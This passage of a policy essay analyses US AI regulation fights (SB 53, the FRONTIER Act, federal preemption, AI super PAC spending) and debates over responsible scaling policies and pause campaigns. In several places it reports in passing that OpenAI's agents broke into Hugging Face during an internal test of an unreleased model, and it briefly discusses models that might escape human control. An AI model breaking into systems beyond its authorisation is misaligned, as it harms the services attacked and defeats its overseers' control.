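Other behaviour counts against the idea that backing for SB 53 was meant to prevent stricter rules. In June 2026, nine months after Anthropic endorsed SB 53, its chief executive Dario Amodei called for mandatory third-party tests, with government power to block or reverse the release of models that failed. Lehane's proposals included shared standards for when developers should slow down or stop. Such proposals are easy to make, and neither company has yet had to operate under such a law. But a company trying to keep regulation weak would be taking a foolish risk by telling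 legislators that they should be able to stop its products.

A forestalling company might also accept one federal law to avoid many state laws. Lehane, speaking for OpenAI, denied wanting to freeze requirements in place. He described a process he called "reverse federalism", in which states would agree on common safeguards that Congress could later adopt.

Critics also accuse large developers of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve themselves. According to NDTV, critics close to the White House say these developers want rules that will protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Lehane likewise said that federal requirements should not apply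 to start-ups or become an indirect way to restrict open-weight models. He argued that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, because frontier companies now largely write their own safety rules.

The exemptions are a good answer to the simplest version of the charge, since a company trying to burden small rivals would be unlikely to ask legislators to exempt them. They are a weaker answer when a rival is about to cross the threshold. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only 0.025% for one earning $20 billion. If OpenAI or Anthropic starts lobbying to lower the thresholds, as Levmore's argument suggests it might, its critics will have a much stronger case.

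### Paying to choose the next legislators

Companies and their investors have also spent heavily on elections, which affect who writes the next rules. Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on US elections, put $79 million of AI-related money into races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to tracker figures cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money came from two opposing networks.

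Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. By September it had raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred its money from being spent on elections, though a donation for other work may free up other funds for them.

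The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the race, $21.3 million, which is 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

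Bores's defeat couldn't undo the RAISE Act, which was already law, so this spending makes sense mainly as an attempt to influence later decisions. It could keep Bores out of Congress and warn other candidates that the same might happen to them. The spending is probably the strongest sign of long-run thinking on the industry's side. But Leading the Future never said the RAISE Act was an improvement, so this isn't a case of rejecting an agreed improvement. Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports that the group says it supports common-sense rules on children's safety and privacy, while its affiliated nonprofit opposes state-level regulation.

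OpenAI supports the RAISE Act, yet its president, Greg Brockman, helps fund a group that spent millions against one of the law's authors. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that OpenAI's positions are consistent if what matters to the company is who writes the rules. That may be right, but Brockman gave the money personally, and he and the company's policy staff may disagree.

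The money did poorly at electing friendlier legislators. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. According to Sledge's analysis, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future's affiliates then spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost, and the network finished the cycle with just over $20 million left. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. On election night, voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. A developer that expects the public to stay this hostile has more reason to accept a modest law now than it had in 2024, because the next one may be stricter.

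## The fight over a federal AI law that overrides state laws

A federal AI law could impose the binding duties that safety advocates want on the largest developers, while freeing those developers from a growing number of state laws. Advocates would get much of the benefit within a year or two. The disadvantage for them would come mostly later, because few states have passed frontier safety laws so far, and the federal law could block many more that may want to. The argument over this trade is the closest AI policy has come to a test of whether people reject an agreed improvement because of its long-run effects.

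### Overriding the states with nothing in return

On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium came with no federal safety duties, so senators who wanted such duties had nothing to gain from it, and their votes aren't evidence of strategic refusal. That November, Republican lawmakers circulated new language to preempt state enforcement of AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. On 11 December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, the order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund.

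Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. But states may weaken their laws before a court decides. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law while suits from xAI and the Justice Department were still pending. EPIC said the replacement dropped many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado may have had reasons other than the lawsuits, but anyone who refused a federal deal to protect state laws had to consider that some of those laws might be weakened anyway.

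### From a broad freeze to a narrow ban

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, the 269-page draft with the three-year freeze. It would have required frontier developers to report to the government and undergo third-party audits, and would have protected whistleblowers (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, *US Federal*, 2026).

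*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. On 16 June, 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed the letter against the freeze. A week earlier, Trahan had told reporters that something "needs to happen this year", according to *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

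On 23 July, seven weeks after releasing the draft, she and Obernolte introduced a much narrower bill in the House, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties grow with the size of the company:

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
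| Large frontier | Over $50 million and at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Give a licensed outside organisation continuing access to assess whether safeguards are adequate |

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals if the danger continued. Defying an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

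In return, Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate the people and businesses that use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers.

To someone who wants safety rules, these duties look better than what exists now. California's SB 53 requires no audits, grants no emergency power, and caps fines at $1 million per violation, whereas the federal bill allows $1 million per violation per day. The bill would also let state attorneys general enforce its reporting and audit duties, which should partly reassure people who don't trust federal officials to enforce them.

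It isn't clear how much existing state law the clause would override. "New" obligations might mean only those states adopt after the federal law passes, in which case SB 53 would survive. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute the clause targets. On either reading, the larger loss is the laws that states haven't written yet.

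The ban also protects anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties begin at 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce official in charge could raise that threshold but not lower it. If better training methods let a company build a dangerous model in 2029 with half the threshold amount of computing, the federal duties would not apply to it, and no state could require an audit for catastrophic risks. A court might read the ban more narrowly, since its headings refer to frontier AI, but an advocate who likes everything the bill does in 2027 could still reasonably worry about 2029.

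### Why an expiry date did not help

In theory, an expiry date should have made the June freeze easier to accept, but state lawmakers opposed it anyway.

One problem was the length of the freeze. In the two-period example, the temporary rule lapses before circumstances change, but many people expect AI to change several times in three years. Suppose the federal duties are worth 1 a year to a state legislator, and he thinks Congress would otherwise pass the same duties three years from now, so he gains 3 from the deal. Under the freeze, he loses 6 in any year when a new danger appears that his state would have dealt with. If he thinks the chance of that is 5% in the first year, 20% in the second and 40% in the third, his expected loss is 6 × 0.65 = 3.9, and he refuses. He would accept a two-year freeze, because his expected loss would be 1.5.

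Opponents could also doubt that the freeze would end on time, since supporters of preemption had asked for ten years only a year earlier. An expiry date also doesn't limit how widely courts apply a freeze. If companies used the freeze in court, as the state lawmakers predicted, a state might win but be unable to enforce its law for most of the three years.

A freeze would also have removed much of the industry's reason to bargain. Developers want a federal law largely because states keep passing their own, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the June draft followed the passage of a frontier safety bill in Illinois. If the federal duties had proved weak, advocates would have had little to offer in exchange for stronger ones until the freeze ended.

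The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had replaced a broad three-year freeze with a narrow ban that would last until Congress repealed it, and Encode preferred the new terms. So for Encode at least, the ban's scope mattered more than its duration. On 1 December Fiefia was still criticising the three-year limit, which Keith describes as part of the "Frontier AI Act". A ban with no end date should worry him more, unless its narrower scope reassures him.

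### A price named in advance

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders to set out minimum terms for the AI framework the Senate was drafting (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They wanted binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that leaves states free to pass stricter laws. The signatories included Encode, Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Alex Bores.

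The signatories did not mention the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would arguably have met their first two demands and clearly failed the third, so its limit on the states seems to have been the main obstacle to their support. They also warned Congress against giving up strong state laws for weaker federal standards. That warning doesn't fit the FRONTIER Act very well when the bill is compared with California's present law. They may have expected the Senate to produce something weaker, or been thinking of strong state laws still to come.

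Under the second interpretation, the signatories were prepared to reject an improvement because of its later effects. But the letter doesn't meet the second condition, because they set terms for a future bill and didn't oppose a particular one. Stating a minimum is also a common way to bargain, and some of them might have accepted less.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January 2027, comes closer to qualifying. In December 2025 he said that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard". On 9 November 2026, six days after his party won the House, he said he would reject a bill that barred states from going beyond federal standards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He is drafting a testing, auditing and disclosure bill that would set minimum standards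 and let states go further.

Lieu became more demanding as a friendlier Congress got closer, as we would expect if he were waiting for it. The summer's AI incidents could also have changed his mind, or he may not consider a ceiling "reasonable". He still wants the current Congress, which ends in January, to pass his AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. So he will accept a partial gain now if the states keep their powers. He probably objects to the ceiling because of what it would stop states from doing later, but he hasn't said that a bill with a ceiling would otherwise be better than no federal law, so he doesn't clearly meet the first condition.

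EPIC mostly doesn't meet that condition. It objected to the content of the White House's March 2026 framework for a national AI law, calling it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Butler is open to a national standard in principle. On 1 December he said Congress should match the strongest state protections. Federal law would then override state law only where the two directly conflict.

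### Anthropic's draft

In October Politico reported that Anthropic was quietly pitching its own federal bill to lawmakers, and a copy leaked. The newsletter thezvi described the bill as similar to the FRONTIER Act but with stronger transparency provisions, weaker enforcement and a stronger override of state law.

Nathan Calvin of Encode thought passing the draft would leave people "less protected against catastrophic risks than we are under existing law". By his reading, it would stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a dangerous model, so only the federal government could suspend one. To do that, a federal agency would have to show in detail that no alternative would prevent an imminent catastrophe, and courts would have to consider the harm to the developer. The FRONTIER Act's ban covers only transparency, audits and incident reporting, so it seems to leave state courts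 able to suspend a model.

Calvin is therefore not rejecting a measure he agrees is an improvement. If he is right about the text, even someone with no interest in future legislation should oppose the draft. Bores similarly found the draft weaker in places than existing state laws, including on reporting deadlines and the internal use of models. That was reason enough for him to oppose it, but he also had a long-run reason, since he thought any limit on future state laws should be "DOA" (dead on arrival).

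The newsletter's author was less sure about the draft's immediate effects and wrote that it wasn't obviously safer than doing nothing. He also disliked the timing, because he saw the weeks after the election as the last chance to get preemption through a Republican Congress. The timing objection concerns later bargaining, but his doubts about the draft itself could explain his opposition on their own.

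Charlie Bullock, a researcher in AI law, partly defended the draft. He called it "pretty reasonable" and said that Anthropic had done more than other frontier developers by proposing it. He thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act by keeping auditors in place continuously and giving them better access to information. He also saw a respectable reason for its weak federal powers, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse strong ones. But he criticised the lack of government licensing for auditors, because without it they might compete to offer developers the cheapest and least demanding audits.

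Bullock expected much more ambitious bills within months and hoped that Anthropic would support them. An advocate would meet the first three conditions if they agreed with his assessment and thought the draft was better than existing law, but asked Congress to reject it to give those bills a better chance. Bullock didn't ask for that. The person who spoke most favorably of the draft also opposed it least, while its harshest critics thought it was harmful.

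In its June policy framework, as Bores quoted it, Anthropic had said that Congress should not override state law without a rigorous federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Bores argued that the leaked draft did not meet this condition.

Journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that Anthropic was terrified of giving the executive branch the ability to stop it at short notice. That could be fear of political abuse, as Bullock suggested, or fear for the business, and the draft is consistent with either. A version that gave the shutdown power to an independent agency, with a lower bar for using it, would help tell the two apart, because a company worried mainly about a hostile president should prefer that version, but one worried mainly about having to stop should not.

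### The case for one national standard

A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a strict state law affects people who had no vote on it. According to Biometric Update, the White House framework gives this as a reason to keep states from regulating AI development. It calls development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. Democrats have made a similar argument. Scott Peters of California, for example, praised the FRONTIER Act for its uniform transparency and safety standards in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

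Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, argued on 1 December that preemption is not a goal in itself and that companies need a consistent approach. He pointed to online safety laws that require age verification while restricting collection of the information that would make it possible. Two states' AI laws could conflict in the same way, and a company that can't obey both may have to withdraw from one of the states.

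Schruers also said that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses. This is a weaker argument for the FRONTIER Act's ban, because the state laws the ban targets mostly concern companies that train very large models, and few small businesses train a model with 10²⁶ operations. The argument applies better to the wider range of state laws on chatbots, hiring and other uses of AI, but the bill would mostly leave those in force.

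Advocates of a uniform national law tend to undersell its safety benefit. Large developers would have one set of audits to prepare for, and regulators could compare the results more easily. But any mistake in the law would also apply nationwide. If Congress sets the wrong threshold, no state can try another one, and Congress may take years to fix it.

### The election and the move to a floor

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Democrats also took full control of government in six more states and now hold 30 governorships (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). More states may therefore pass AI laws whatever Congress does.

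Sixteen days later, Trahan published her outline of the FRONTIER Act with floor preemption. The outline is also stricter than the July bill in other ways. Developers would face continuing outside assessments once they had spent $5 billion on AI over three years, half the July threshold. Assessors would work on site with access to internal models and staff, and the Commerce Department, rather than the developers, would eventually choose them. If a company failed to fix a problem, the department could order it to act, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Politico reported that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

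A federal law that sets only a floor, which states can exceed, removes most of the later drawback for advocates. If a new danger appears in 2029 and Congress is slow, California can still act. Advocates could still fear that a federal law would make the public complacent, but they would not have to give up future state laws to get federal duties.

If the federal law is only a floor, which states can exceed, developers lose most of what they were getting in exchange. Suppose complying with the federal law costs a company 10 units a year, and each differing state law adds 2. The company pays 10 under the July bill, however many states want to legislate. It pays 30 under a floor if ten states go further. With no federal law and ten similar state laws, it might pay 28 (10 for the first and 2 for each of the other nine). A company that opposes a floor therefore has an ordinary financial reason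 to do so, so it fails the fourth condition. It might still support a floor if it expected states to copy the federal law, or if it wanted its rivals to meet the same safety standard.

Under a floor, somebody also has to decide which laws are more protective. If federal law required companies to report many kinds of incidents within 15 days, and a state law required them to report only deaths, but within one day, each law would be stricter in one respect. Companies could take such disputes to court, so a floor would not end the litigation that state lawmakers feared.

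### Whether waiting has paid

The terms have clearly improved for the people who objected in June. In less than six months, the sponsors' broad freeze became a narrow ban, and Trahan then replaced the ban with a floor. The first change came more than three months before the election, so the objectors didn't need a friendlier Congress to get it. The election helped bring about the second, and the summer's AI incidents probably did too. In June, the objectors couldn't have counted on OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face.

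As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. Trahan had not released the full text of her new version by 29 November. The July bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

The election did not give the objectors full control either. In the model of waiting for allies, holding out works best when one side wins both the power to propose and the power to veto. Democrats will control what reaches a vote, but they are four seats short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster in the Senate. President Trump can veto a bill, and Democrats would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. His administration wants a "minimally burdensome national standard" that limits the states,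 which a federal floor would not do. When control is divided, the model suggests a reformer should usually have taken what was available.

But that advice assumes that the July terms were available, and they may never have been. It also matters whether an advocate who refuses them can still get them later. Suppose the July bill could have passed at once and would have provided 1 unit of benefit a year for ten years. A floor version would provide 1.5 units a year but couldn't pass until a year later, so its total would be 13.5 units. If refusing the July terms means losing them for good, waiting makes sense only if the floor version has more than about a 74% chance of passing. If the advocate could still get the July terms a year later, she would have 9 units even if the floor version failed, so waiting makes sense if its chance of passing is above about 22%.

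The July terms will probably still be available, because CCIA still wants a national standard and has more to fear from the states than it did in the summer. So waiting looks like a reasonable bet for now, although it hasn't produced a law. Advocates also can't bargain with preemption if they never intend to accept it in exchange for something else.

The delay has probably done less harm so far than its length suggests. The July bill gave large developers at least a year after enactment before they had to publish a framework or hire an auditor. Even if Congress had passed it on 30 September 2026, the public would not be benefiting from those duties yet. If Congress passes the same duties in June 2027, they will begin nine months later than they could have. State laws such as SB 53 remain in force in the meantime.

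The bill set no waiting period for the emergency power. Had it passed in September, the Commerce Secretary could already suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one that a company was using only internally. Lieu's Kill Switch Act covers only systems that a company offers to others, whereas the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released. Nobody can say whether the government would have used the emergency power this autumn. If a disaster that it could have prevented happens before Congress acts, the harm from waiting will be far greater than that of nine months of missing audits.

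## Pause advocates and voluntary safety commitments

Some people want AI companies to stop building more capable models, either for some years or for good. Almost every measure in AI policy falls far short of that, so they have more chances than anyone else to reject measures they agree are improvements. One of their first big disputes, in autumn 2023, was over responsible scaling policies (RSPs). In these voluntary policies, a company promises to have certain safeguards in place before its models reach certain levels of capability, and to hold back if it doesn't.

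Anthropic wrote the first responsible scaling policy (RSP) in September 2023. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had developed the idea with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

### A bargain between people who disagree about the danger

An RSP is a set of conditional commitments. For example, if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, its developer must have stronger protections in place against misuse and theft of the model.

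People can agree on a conditional commitment to pause even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Suppose a campaigner thinks there is a 60% chance that a company's models will be able to do X within three years, and the company thinks the chance is 5%. Pausing would cost the company 100, so it won't pause today. But it expects a promise to pause if a model can do X to cost only 5, so it will make the promise if it earns more than that in goodwill. The less likely the company thinks X is, the less it expects the promise to cost. If the campaigner values a pause once a model can do X at 50, the promise is worth 30 to her.

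In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. He liked responsible scaling policies (RSPs) largely because he thought people who disagreed with him should all still be able to support a pause under stated conditions. Some of them thought the risks were far-fetched, some expected safety research to keep up, and some cared more about staying ahead of other countries. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president.

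Now suppose the company can rewrite its promise, and there is a 90% chance that it will do so once a model can do X. The promise is then worth only 3 to the campaigner, and the company's expected loss from it falls to 0.5, so the company is even more willing to make it. The campaigner should refuse to support the promise if she would lose more than 3 by doing so, perhaps because politicians would stop listening when she asks for a law. The company has little reason to rewrite the promise until it is about to bind, so years of compliance before then are only weak evidence that the company will keep it.

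### The case that RSPs lead to a pause

*RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) sets out the argument in full. Hubinger worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its responsible scaling policy, though he praised pause campaigners for building public support for regulation.

He thought testers could already tell fairly reliably whether a model *could* do something dangerous if it tried, but not whether it *would* try. He therefore argued that companies should commit to capability tests now and include an explicit placeholder for the safety tests that more powerful models would need. If nobody had invented those tests by the time a model might be able to escape human control, the company would have to stop scaling.

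Hubinger argued that companies would accept this because the strict parts applied only to future models, and people give up future gains more easily than present ones. He expected governments to act next, since once 80% of companies had adopted safety standards, forcing the other 20% to adopt them would be an obvious step. He also thought early wins would bring more influence, citing research that US presidents' successes in Congress tend to lead to further successes. If he was right, campaigners gain bargaining power by accepting a modest measure.

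He ended by challenging pause advocates to ask companies to write the condition for ending a pause into an RSP, since anyone who wants a pause presumably has some idea of what should end it. Someone who wants a permanent stop could ask for thresholds that no company can meet.

This last step is the weakest. Companies make conditional promises because they expect to meet the conditions, and few would knowingly accept an impossible one. In the comments on *RSPs are pauses done right*, one critic said a pause should end once scientists know much better how to build advanced AI without a large risk of extinction. That condition is clear, but nobody could turn it into a test that a company could run on a model.

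Karnofsky acknowledged the complacency effect, in which governments might treat RSPs as sufficient and do nothing more. But he argued that governments would treat the companies' standards as a minimum if political support for regulation was strong, and that those standards might be the best anyone could get if it was weak. He added that opposing improvements because people might mistake them for enough "feels icky to me in a way that's hard to articulate".

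His reply doesn't address the case where there is enough support to pass some law but not enough to decide what goes in it. Legislators may then copy whatever standard the industry already has.

### The case that RSPs replace one

Simeon Campos, who had spent about ten months working on AI standards, thought this would happen. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (Campos, 2023) began by comparing RSPs with safety practice in other dangerous industries. US regulators require a reactor design to limit core damage to no more than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic's policy described some dangers only as "unlikely", which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Campos argued that nobody could hold the company to account without a number.

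Campos then objected to an escape clause that METR had suggested, which would let a company keep scaling if it believed that its competitors' models posed unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else. He called this the "white knight clause" and pointed out that every AI company thinks it is one of the good ones.

Campos also expected politics to make RSPs harmful by default. He thought companies would lobby for a weak version and officials wouldn't be able to tell it from a strong one. Officials would like the weak version because it appeared to make safety compatible with rapid progress. Supporters said that companies would raise their standards over time, but Campos doubted that there was time. He asked for an example of any industry that had made such improvements within five years, and noted that aviation had needed decades and many crashes.

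A supporter of RSPs replied under the essay that nearly all of this missed the point. Everyone agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient, the supporter argued, and the question was whether adopting them would make better rules easier or harder to get later. The supporter expected adoption to make them easier to get, because AI's growing economic impact would keep giving governments new chances to act. In the terms of the general test for refusal, the two sides disagreed about *p₁*, the chance of reaching the long-run goal if the modest measure goes ahead, and neither had much evidence for its view.

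Campos came closer to rejecting an agreed improvement than any AI developer did. He wanted companies to rename their responsible scaling policies (RSPs) "voluntary safety commitments" and drafted a disclaimer for them. In it he conceded that RSPs "help to improve safety", but wrote that companies couldn't show they were sufficient and that governments shouldn't adopt them as policy. Commenting as simeon c, he also told Karnofsky that RSPs would be more likely to do good if METR's post opened with Karnofsky's own views on pausing.

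None of those changes would alter a safeguard. Campos was evidently worried about what policymakers would do after reading the documents, which meets the third condition. He openly called for people to push back against the framing. But he also found serious gaps in the policies themselves, and he wrote the concession for companies to make rather than making it himself. He nearly meets the first condition, and it is unclear whether he meets the fourth.

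### What Anthropic did with its promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) did well in its first real test. In May 2025 the company could no longer make a good case that some of its models posed little risk of helping people build chemical or biological weapons, so it switched on the policy's stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic that January, believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something very like the RSP.

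Hubinger's other predictions were also fairly accurate for a time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first RSP. Anthropic (2026), in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, credits such policies with informing California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code of practice.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the old version as setting out the safeguards required at each level of capability and including a commitment to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It sets nonbinding public goals on which the company will grade itself. Anthropic also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside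 review in some circumstances.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for dropping its commitment to pause. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it was unclear whether the commitment applied. Second, governments had done less than it had hoped. Third, one company might not be able to achieve the safeguards for the next levels alone. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quotes the full policy's warning that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

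That is the white knight's reasoning, and it had entered the policy well before 2026. Under the first version, other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. The second allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold first. Campos was therefore right about the clause, and he said so in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also claimed vindication for having called the policy empty. But in a comment on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a discussion of the change, a reader asked where he had said this beforehand, so his claim is weaker evidence unless someone can find the prediction.

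Campos's prediction about policymakers did less well, or at least less clearly. California and New York now require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but not to stop when their safeguards fall short. Hubinger was right that governments would build on what companies had volunteered, but so far these states have mostly used the least demanding part. It is unclear whether they would have passed anything stronger if RSPs had never existed. In early 2025, a commenter on Hubinger's post offered what seems a fair correction, that voluntary RSPs were not "pauses done right" but might be if international regulation backed them.

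In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defended the revision and took significant responsibility for it. He wrote that a voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that the point was to push companies to work harder on safeguards, to try out rules that governments could adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. Christiano (2023), another early supporter, had listed a higher chance of a pause among the benefits in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*.

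Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One reader of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In terms of the earlier example, people like him supported a promise they valued at 30, but it was worth much less.

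There is a reasonable defence of breaking the promise. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the models from state-backed hackers by then without something close to a pause, possibly for years. Because the evidence of danger was still ambiguous, he thought the world would treat a pause by one company as a false alarm. If so, keeping the promise might have achieved little. But Anthropic kept its commitment when doing so was moderately difficult and rewrote it before it became very difficult to keep, as a sceptic of conditional promises would expect.

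### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and called on the industry to coordinate the pace of progress and on governments to cooperate globally. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

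This gives limited support to Hubinger's view that one company's promise can lead to another's and that commitments can become stronger. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and the public was alarmed, so both companies had other reasons to act. The FRONTIER Act, already before Congress, would also have required something similar of the largest developers. The companies may have been responding to the bill, whereas Hubinger expected legislation to follow companies' commitments.

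Embedded evaluators could fix one weakness of conditional commitments, because someone outside the company would help judge whether a model has the capability that triggers the commitment. They could also tell the public if the company was about to rewrite its commitment, but they couldn't stop the change unless a law or contract gave them that power. Campos wanted an independent body to choose the people who assess a company's risks, and an evaluator whom the company can replace doesn't meet that standard.

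On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for AI risks. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

The voluntary accord had a presidential signing ceremony, so it should have made people complacent if weak measures have that effect. Politicians showed little sign of complacency, since Trahan published a stricter version of the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. This isn't a clean test, because an election came in between and politicians might have asked for even more without the accord. But it does suggest that weak measures don't easily calm people while frightening news keeps arriving.

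### Refusing, declining to help and asking for more

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the best-known call for a pause. Its open letter asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide shutdown and did not sign the letter calling for a six-month moratorium. In an article for *Time*, he called the moratorium better than none and "an improvement on the margin", but said that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He meets the first condition more clearly than anyone else in the AI cases. He doesn't meet the second, because he praised the people who signed and didn't campaign against the letter. Withholding a signature takes some support away from a measure, but it is much weaker opposition than trying to defeat it.

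Several researchers declined to sign for nearly the opposite reason. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-generated media. But they thought fear and hype about powerful digital minds overshadowed these recommendations. They wanted regulators to focus on companies already causing harm, by requiring transparency and accountability and by protecting exploited workers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the letter would make real problems harder to address and help the companies it was meant to restrain.

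These critics objected partly out of concern about later outcomes, but they didn't consider the pause itself an improvement. They approved of other items on the list. Their worry about distraction was plausible in 2023, though a later experiment by Hoes and Gilardi found no sign of such distraction among the public.

Campaign groups have opposed some modest measures and supported others. Before the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against superintelligence, urged governments not to endorse scaling policies. Soon afterwards it campaigned to keep the most general AI models within the EU's AI Act, even though the Act doesn't halt AI development. Unlike scaling policies, which left the decisions to companies, the Act would bind them.

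In 2025 PauseAI, which organises protests for a global pause, accused Google of breaking a voluntary commitment to publish safety information by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a full report. About 60 British parliamentarians signed its open letter. A group that would accept nothing less than a pause would have little reason to campaign for a company to keep a voluntary promise, unless it expected the broken promise to be a good argument for a law.

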